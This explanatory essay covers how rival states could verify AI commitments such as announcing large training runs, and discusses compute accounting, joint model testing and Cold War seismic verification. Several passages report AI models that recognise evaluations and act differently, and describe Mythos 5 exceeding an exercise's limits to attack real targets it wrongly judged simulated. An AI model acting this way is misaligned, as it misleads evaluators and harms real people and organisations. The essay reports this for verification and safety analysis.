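# Verifying AI development between rival states without a formal treaty

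## What rival states would need to know about each other's AI

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party is keeping a stated commitment. Governments developed the practice over decades of arms control, mostly around treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, several of which gave foreign inspectors a right of entry. No such treaty covers artificial intelligence. The September 2026 summit between the United States and China produced plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Either country may still want to know whether the other is keeping its commitments on AI, before a treaty exists or in place of one.

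Suppose one government tells another that it will announce every training run above a set size. In a training run, developers build an AI model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers. The promise is mild, since it forbids nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar rule among those that states might one day want to check: public disclosure of all the most advanced models and the computing that went into them. Over the following year, the first government announces three runs. The second government does not know whether the announcements described those runs accurately, or whether there were other runs above the set size that went unannounced.

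### What a training run leaves to observe

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) identifies data, algorithms and compute as the three inputs to a model. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in operations. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and copy the model.

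A promise about runs "above a set size" needs a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, notes that negotiators can set the threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. A thousand chips working for ten months perform about as many operations as ten thousand chips working for one month, so a developer could stay under a speed limit by using fewer chips for longer. A limit on total operations would prevent this, but the other side would have to track operations over time.

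In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that training the largest models took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This scale is the main reason most proposals for checking AI promises start from compute. Baker and colleagues argue that electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of training, and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

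Once a training run ends, most of its footprint is gone, and the model's weights are a file that can be copied. Harack and colleagues point out that people can modify and run large open models at small scale on ordinary consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Serving millions of users still takes many chips, but storing a spare copy does not, and a state would find it very hard to prove that no spare copy exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest close monitoring of the data centre and security strong enough to stop the weights from leaving it. This only helps if the other side learns of the model while it is still in one place, and a government that misses the training run may learn of it too late.

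Checks also cannot wait for a product launch, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing a rival's public AI products is a poor substitute for seeing how the rival uses its chips. Such tests miss whatever the rival runs in private, such as a cyber-attack operation or risky research. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve a different model. And testers can learn little from a model's behaviour about its training history, which is what the promise in the example concerns.

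Scher and Thiergart work through a similar case, in which the checking government first locates its rival's AI chips, then sets aside facilities too small to matter, and then confirms that the remaining ones had no room for an unannounced training run. For the last step, it accounts for how the chip-hours were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and so 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If work verified as harmless explains 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a run that needs 5 million. But twenty-five such data centres would together have 5 million unexplained chip-hours every month, enough for the same run. Scher and Thiergart worry about this because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and they conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

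### Promises, checks and gestures

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting observations, and verification also includes judging compliance. A state can monitor a new data centre by photographing it from orbit, but it would need much more evidence to verify that the data centre has hosted no unannounced training run. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call the whole process deeply political because the same facts may lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on relations at the time.

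A trust-building measure is a step meant to reduce fear and misunderstanding, whether or not it yields evidence of compliance. Hotlines and expert visits are typical examples. Such measures can be valuable because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may do more damage than one that overlooks a breach. But they serve a different purpose from verification. Harack and colleagues describe them as measures that could accompany verification but are not designed to be verifiable themselves.

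According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, verification detects breaches, deters them, and builds confidence by giving an honest state a regular way to demonstrate its honesty. They also warn that a cheating state may submit to verification to claim a "clean bill of health".

The promise can take several forms. A treaty is legally binding and usually sets out how the parties will check on each other, while a political commitment has no legal force. Two states can also make matching unilateral pledges, each announcing its own restraint and expecting the other to do the same. Companies and institutes can make their own agreements too. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration run by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without seeing that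 data. Such an arrangement can yield good evidence about the company that takes part, but it doesn't show what that company's government or other companies are doing.

How binding a promise is and how easily it can be checked are separate matters, as two nuclear cases show. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow made parallel pledges, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for checking. Patton and Podvig nevertheless regard American compliance as certain, because US military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to see that the ships carry none. They think Russia probably complied too, but they are much less confident because its processes are closed. By contrast, in 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Both sides promised to stay within its numerical limits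 but stopped the verification activities, so compliance that had been easy to check became hard to check, even though the limits had not changed.

Two rival states can make the same pledge about AI, both without inspection, and one can be much more credible than the other. Voluntary openness can narrow that difference, but Patton and Podvig note that the state offering access also chooses which sites to show, so a suspicious rival can always object that the relevant work is happening elsewhere.

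### Four questions for any option

A government weighing up some way of checking a rival's promise, whether a joint laboratory or a sensor on a power cable, can put the same questions to it:

1. Does it show that a declaration is correct?
2. Does it show that the declaration is complete?
3. Would it reveal a breach in time to act?
4. What secrets does it expose?

A declaration is a party's statement of what it has or does, such as a list of its data centres or training runs. It is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In the example, checking correctness means checking the three announced runs, and checking completeness means finding out whether there was a fourth.

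The distinction between correct and complete declarations comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. A safeguards chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021) records that the agency uncovered a covert Iraqi weapons programme in 1991, and that in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. Checking only whether Iraq's declarations were accurate would not have exposed a programme they omitted.

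Checking that a state's declaration is complete is much harder than checking that it is accurate. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Because chips are finite, the more of a country's known chips the checking side can tie to innocent work, the fewer remain for anything else, although secret chip production would make this count unreliable. Baker and colleagues distinguish omitted runs on undeclared chips from those in the idle hours of a known data centre. They add that a cheating state will choose whichever route is least well guarded, so the chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance of detecting it on that route. If checks on declared runs would catch 95 per cent of lies and the search for hidden data centres would find 10 per cent of them, a competent cheat would use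 a hidden data centre and face a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

Even a correct and complete declaration can describe a breach. For example, a government might promise to announce a training run beforehand but report it, truthfully, only afterwards.

For UNIDIR and VERTIC, the key test of a verification system is whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model compute doubles every six months, so a follower that waits until month 24 to cheat needs only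 5.74 months. The time left for a response is even shorter, because a government needs some of it to restart its own programme.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario and depend on assumptions about growth and what each country stands to gain. The trend is more robust than the numbers. As long as compute keeps growing, the same delay in detection does more harm each year. By Gan's figures, a method that takes eight months to expose a breach would be adequate at the start of the pause but useless two years later. A breach of the announcement promise also needs to be discovered before the run finishes, because afterwards the weights may already be in several places.

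A state's willingness to agree depends on which secrets it would have to reveal. Each side wants to see more than it wants to show, and Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. Declaring a list of data centres is fairly low-risk. A rival could use the list to choose targets in a war, but Baker and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full record of what the chips computed would be more damaging because it would contain model weights and training methods, which a rival could use immediately. States are therefore least willing to hand over the evidence that would best show whether they declared a training run accurately.

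### How far a piece of evidence should move a suspicion

Almost any friendly act by a rival counts a little in the rival's favour. The useful question is how much, and probability theory has a simple rule for it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly a state suspects the other side of cheating before it sees new evidence, and the posterior odds express how strongly it does afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the other side is cheating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other side is honest. Evidence that is about equally likely in both cases has a ratio near one and barely changes the odds, however pleasant or impressive it is.

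Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, which gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The two sides then hold a series of cordial meetings. An honest rival would hold such meetings in 95 per cent of cases and a dishonest one in 85 per cent, since a dishonest rival also benefits from appearing friendly. Dividing 0.85 by 0.95 gives a ratio of about 0.89. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio lowers them to about 0.22, so the estimated chance of cheating falls from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

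Suppose instead that the government has a monitor that catches 80 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases. The chance that the monitor stays silent is 20 per cent if the rival is cheating and 95 per cent if it is honest, a ratio of about 0.21. Silence therefore lowers the odds of cheating from 0.25 to about 0.05, which means the probability falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. An alarm would raise the probability to 80 per cent, which is serious but still leaves a one in five chance that the rival did nothing wrong.

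Fourteen rounds of cordial meetings would achieve far less than the one silent monitor. They would match it if the ratios could be multiplied, but the rule allows that only when each round is independent of the others, and a government that can keep up appearances in one round can do so in the rest.

The monitor's figure is also fragile, because it depends on how many of the possible sites the monitor covers. Suppose it watches only declared data centres, and a cheat would use an undeclared one half the time. The same device then catches 40 per cent of breaches, and when it detects nothing, the suspicion falls to about 14 per cent. Anyone who quotes a detection rate for a monitoring technology should say which breaches it covers.

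Some doubt will remain even after all agreed checks. UNIDIR and VERTIC hold that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, partly because a state that cannot be sure of cheating undetected may decide not to try. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a checking party might accept. States have tolerated more doubt when the stakes were lower. Harack and colleagues note that the treaty banning chemical weapons had to wait decades for a solution to verification, while the one banning biological weapons went ahead with no verification protocol, in part because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government could reasonably accept a 5 per cent chance that a rival is breaking a promise to announce training runs, but not the same chance that it is breaking a promise to stop them.

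## Scientific exchange and joint testing on AI

Scientists in rival countries can work together on AI safety before their governments have agreed on anything. This work ranges from a few days of discussion among professors to a proposed laboratory where Americans and Chinese would build the world's best AI model together. Most of it provides little evidence about compliance. A government would learn the most if the other side handed over a model or opened a facility, but those are the requests governments have the most reason to refuse.

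### Dialogues, visits and shared papers

Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together experts who do not speak for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are one such series. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group met first in Oxford, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants share their opinions and published knowledge, and they usually sign a statement.

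In Beijing in 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) drew red lines, including a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously or deceive their creators. The summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, urges states to promote independent research on verification. The text published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also calls on developers to demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems would stay within the red lines. Each state would therefore check its own companies, and a rival would still need some way to learn the result.

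The Shanghai statement of 2025 concerned human control of advanced AI. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed it, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. In London in 2026, the scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyber-attack capabilities of a state, and called on governments to coordinate prevention. Washington can learn from these statements what prominent Chinese scientists are willing to sign, but it cannot use them to verify what is running in a Chinese data centre.

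Visits also help people get to know each other. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence for a seminar on AI safety. On such visits, delegates meet the people and hear the ideas that their hosts choose to present.

Co-authored research leaves a more durable product. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author. Larger groups write reviews of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on over 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Contributors from 11 countries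 worked on the first edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site. In all these cases, participants mostly share knowledge they were ready to publish.

### What rivals could share at low risk

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers led from Oxford, asked what a state could lose by working with a rival on technical safety. They describe four dangers:

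- Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might expose secrets outside AI. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It might give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against these dangers.

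| Area of joint work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

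Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score lowest for risk because drafting them mostly involves writing down what all sides already know. The remaining worry is that states and companies will use standard-setting to favour their own interests, as they have before.

Verification research develops technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre. Its risk ratings are low because it checks what a state has already disclosed instead of seeking out its secrets. For example, once a rival has named a model and the dataset it claims to have used, the check only has to establish whether the model was trained on that data. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They add that states will trust a checking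 tool more if they helped to develop it, and that joint development makes the tool more likely to work with both sides' equipment.

Joint research on verification tools has its own risks. Engineers may need to know a good deal about a rival's chips to design a check for them, and a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

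Shared infrastructure (computers and software) can be used for almost anything, including work that the partners never agreed to. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, draws on expertise that states guard closely. Testers also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival can reuse. One such technique, instructing a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

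These ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and the study does not assess the benefits of cooperation, which matter when choosing between the areas. Protocols are safe to share largely because neither side has to reveal anything private, but for the same reason, sharing them produces no evidence about what the other side is doing. Research on verification looks like the better choice because it may produce a tool for checking compliance, although it provides no evidence of compliance while it is under way.

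None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Beijing might rate the risks in the table differently. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Chinese worries about tampering and backdoors in American AI chips, which under US rules must pass through the United States for testing before they reach Chinese buyers. It presents these worries as one reason for Beijing's caution about buying the chips. A government with such worries could rate joint work on verification hardware as more than a minimal-to-moderate risk.

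Chinese and Western researchers have since written about verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and sort the methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Two members of Bucknall's group, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, co-wrote the paper.

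### A joint test, step by step

That table rates evaluations as riskier than protocols, yet national AI institutes already run them jointly. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and these form an international network. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, describes an exercise with nine participants, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. Neither China nor the United States is listed, although some tasks were in Mandarin. The participants contributed test tasks, translations and human graders, and cared more about improving their methods than about the scores. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the network agreed on principles such as reproducibility in February 2026, but that its members were still discussing what information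 to share.

A smaller exercise between South Korea and Singapore shows how such a test works. The two countries' institutes tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, would leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the results, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in more detail.

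They first chose three models: a large closed one (A), a large open-weight one (B) and a smaller open-weight one (C). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while outsiders normally use a closed model through its developer's service. The published results leave out the models' names.

Each institute then gave the models access to tools such as email, calendars and databases in its own test environment. Most of the tools were local imitations, so that a mistaken message would do no harm. The tasks included handling a refund and preparing for a new employee's arrival, with another AI model playing the user. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each model, for 660 runs in all.

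The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some on whether the agent had done the job and others on whether it had protected the data. They kept the wording as factual as possible. For example, a grader had to decide whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether the agent had been careful. A fourth model graded the runs, and people rechecked a tenth of them. The people disagreed with the model on 6 or 7 per cent of the judgements about correctness and 18 per cent of those about safety.

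The last step was to compare results.

| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Fully safe and correct runs, Singapore | Fully safe and correct runs, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. The Singapore institute attributes the gap to differences in set-up and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Model A in Korea had almost the same share of fully safe runs as Model B in Singapore, so someone who saw only those two figures might think they came from the same model.

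The Korean results also show that a safety score can be misleading when a model is bad at its job. Models B and C each met about 60 per cent of the safety criteria that applied to them, but Model C met only 7 per cent of the criteria for doing the job, against 59 per cent for Model B. Model C usually failed before it could leak anything, and 82 per cent of its safety criteria never applied. A developer who wanted a respectable safety score could get part of the way by submitting such a model. The institutes noticed the problem because they also counted how often a criterion did not apply.

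### What a good score leaves open

If the United States and China ran a test like this and a Chinese model did well, the American testers would know how that model behaved in that set-up. They would still have to trust that Chinese companies and agencies were using the same model. Baker and colleagues' warning that a dishonest developer could serve a special model to a known tester also applies here. Scores alone would be a poor way to detect a switch, because they can vary widely without any deception. The same model's share of safe and correct runs fell from 39 per cent in Singapore's test to 8 per cent in Korea's.

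The tested and deployed versions of a model can also differ for honest reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability in 2026, the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. Testers have good reason to test without safeguards when they want to know the worst a model can do, but their results then describe a set-up that ordinary users never encounter.

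Developers also decide which versions to submit. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). If a company can withhold a model from a friendly government, a rival government should expect gaps in what it gets to see.

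Even when testers have the right model, it may detect that it is being tested. In the network's earlier exercise, agents encountered addresses such as bob@example.com and tended to treat the whole situation as artificial. Korea and Singapore therefore used realistic names and data, but Baek and colleagues still found behaviour that reflected awareness of a simulation.

The best recent figures on models' awareness of being tested concern Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema describes how the company got them. An investigator reviewed transcripts of safety audits using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier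 models, but cheema complains that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

The more tests a model recognises, the more those tests can understate its misbehaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.5 per cent. If it recognises nine out of ten, they will measure 1.9 per cent, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

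The British test suggests that a model can behave worse in tests than in use. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model that suspects a test may therefore hide bad behaviour, or may behave badly because it thinks the situation isn't real, so a tester cannot correct the score simply by assuming that the model behaves somewhat worse in use.

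Anthropic could at least measure the internals of its own model. A foreign institute that can only send requests and read the answers could not repeat that measurement, and few developers would give a rival the internal access this requires.

Joint testing would do little to verify the promise to announce every large training run, even if all these problems disappeared, because testers see only the finished models that the other side has chosen to show them.

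### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build their models together. Models are computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy, and the paper argues that if each country always shared its best model, neither could gain a decisive lead. However, a country might secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

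One proposal is for the United States and China to build a joint laboratory so good that no secret project could beat it. It would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The staff would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly in half, since a country that cannot run the best model gains little from having it.

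Each government would know a great deal about what happened inside such a laboratory, but much less about whether the other side had a better one elsewhere. Hiring the best researchers would help somewhat, because a secret project would have to manage without them and colleagues might notice if many left. But somebody would still have to account for the chips outside the laboratory, which is the same completeness problem the states started with. Each country could also go on training its own copy of the model in private.

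If the two states divided their computing power in half, they would expose more secrets than in any other form of exchange. Goldstein and Salib accept this and count the flow of ideas between the two sides as a benefit. In 2026 the two governments are far from such an arrangement, as they are struggling to complete even a sale of chips. According to the Fudan group, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any by late May, partly because of American licensing conditions and Chinese caution.

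A smaller joint project may be more realistic. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, where the partners could also test methods of verifying what the machines do. Neither side would learn anything about the rest of the other's chips, but both would gain some experience with tools that might provide that information.

### Whether exchange helps without verification

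A supporter of exchange could accept all of these limits and still think it worthwhile. Verification matters most when the other side could gain by cheating, and breaking some promises would gain it little. If China promised to keep models with strong hacking abilities away from criminals and then failed, those criminals could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Once both governments understand the danger, each has its own reason to act. The London statement relied on a shared threat of this kind, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aim in similar terms in May 2026. The argument is much weaker for a promise to slow or stop training, because a side that broke it would gain an advantage over its rival.

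Scientists can help create that shared understanding. Stephen Clare, lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told China Daily that the report began as a way to build common evidence when governments agreed on little about the technical facts. Common terms also help. If one side used the planned incident line only for accidents that cause damage and the other also reported near misses, they would draw different conclusions from a month with no reports. In a crisis, officials may get a technical explanation sooner if their scientists already know whom to call.

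The Fudan group argues that communication becomes more valuable when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing. Some former US officials support talks for a more competitive reason, to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing can see this too and choose its representatives accordingly. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side at the only round of talks in 2024. It also presents the critics' argument that Beijing uses engagement as cover for complaints about export controls.

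Even scientists who want to be frank may not know about secret work. Suppose a government is breaking its promise, and a given professor has a 10 per cent chance of knowing and, if he or she knows, a 50 per cent chance of letting something slip. The professor would then give nothing away in 95 per cent of cases if the government is cheating, and in all cases if it is honest. A rival that put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent before talking to the professor would lower it only to about 19 per cent after hearing nothing suspicious. The professor's sincerity makes no difference to this result, because someone who has never heard of a project will sincerely deny that it exists.

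People who know more may not be free to speak. Bucknall and colleagues describe the rules that apply to academics who work with researchers in rival countries, such as export controls and checks against sanctions lists. These rules make sense, but they prevent researchers from discussing the most informative subjects.

Governments worry most that exchange will pass on useful capabilities. Hinton suggested in Shanghai that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, but some of that research also makes models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. The exchange might also be uneven, since research on the safety of the most advanced models is better established in the United States than in China, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. It still considers sharing approaches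 to testing for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable possible results of talks between the two countries. A leader can gain from making its rival safer, as the United States did when it shared basic designs for nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. How far this holds for AI depends on the technique. A method for recognising that a model is trying to evade control would be of little use to a rival in an attack, whereas techniques for bringing out a model's best hacking performance would be much more useful.

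### Exchange in late 2026

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US and China agreed in September to continue talking about AI safety. Experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but American accusations of AI theft were making cooperation harder. A White House memorandum that spring had alleged "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models, that is, to train new models on their answers. A joint test that lets a rival put large numbers of questions to a model would also give the rival some opportunity to distil it.

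Unofficial contacts were going better. They included the London meeting, the paper on verification and, in July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has sections on secure infrastructure for evaluations and on the risk of losing control of AI. There was also some Chinese support for hard evidence of safety. After the British institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University published an article titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026).

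Joint testing had made less progress, even between companies that share a government and a legal system. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's publicly released models.

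## What earlier scientific exchanges between rivals established

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit on nuclear tests, and scientists from both countries took instruments to the test sites to find out whether it had. Each side could check the other's data. In another exchange that decade, Soviet doctors toured the United States with a false explanation of an anthrax outbreak. They persuaded some leading American scientists, who had only the evidence the doctors chose to bring.

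### Seismic stations beside the test sites

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side could check the other from abroad with seismometers, which record waves travelling through the earth. Analysts convert the size of the waves, expressed as a magnitude, into a yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size:

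magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

A and B are constants, and the correction allows for differences in the rock. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens the waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an equal American one. When American analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

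In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If a site inflated readings as much as the Alaskan one did, a lawful 100-kiloton test would still look like 194 kilotons after half the correction was applied on the formula's logarithmic scale. Between 1981 and 1990, US administrations repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations.

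In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), offered to collect better data. NRDC physicist Thomas Cochran presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May, and Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained his government's approval within a week. *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (NRDC, 1986) describes an agreement to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country, to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. According to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), American and Soviet seismologists opened the first station on 9 July and had three running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the Kazakh test site.

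The Soviet government had unilaterally suspended testing in 1985, so for the first seven months the stations, which stood near a test site, could have recorded a breach of that pledge. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the conditions became much stricter. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments, and the team could not switch them on again until an official returned. Because travel was slow, the stations were off about half the time.

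Cochran thought this tolerable because the project's main purpose was to show that such stations could detect unannounced tests. The Soviet government also had to notify the NRDC before each test, which it had never done for outsiders. But if the stations had been the only monitors, a secret test at a random moment would have had an even chance of going unrecorded, and the Soviet government, which controlled the shutdowns, could have hidden a test completely by timing it for one.

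The stations could still record American tests in Nevada, which helped with the dispute about yields. A wave weakens by the same amount whether it travels from Nevada to Kazakhstan or the other way. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so the readings in Kazakhstan showed how much the route weakened the waves, and analysts could use that figure to correct their estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

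The data also bore on the harder problem of detecting a test muffled by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Seismologists had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if tests were muffled this way, provided that high-frequency waves travelled well through Soviet rock. The first recordings from Kazakhstan fitted that assumption. In September 1987 the joint team set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to study further how well the waves travelled.

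The American half of the project went less smoothly. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring method. They refused, so they had to choose the sites during a seven-day stay in California, using slides, maps and rock samples. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 official stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the country.

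Cochran advocated a test ban, and Christopher Paine, who co-wrote the 1993 history, worked for the NRDC, so neither account of the administration's motives is neutral. But the instruments did stay. In 1988, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy on a wider network, planned to have about 20 stations. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that private organisations can achieve things politicians cannot.

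### Two explosions in 1988

Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Engineers use how fast the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock, and from that the yield. The Reagan administration called this a direct measurement, but Van der Vink and Paine object that it, too, infers the yield from the motion of the rock, and that misjudging the distance to the explosion by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

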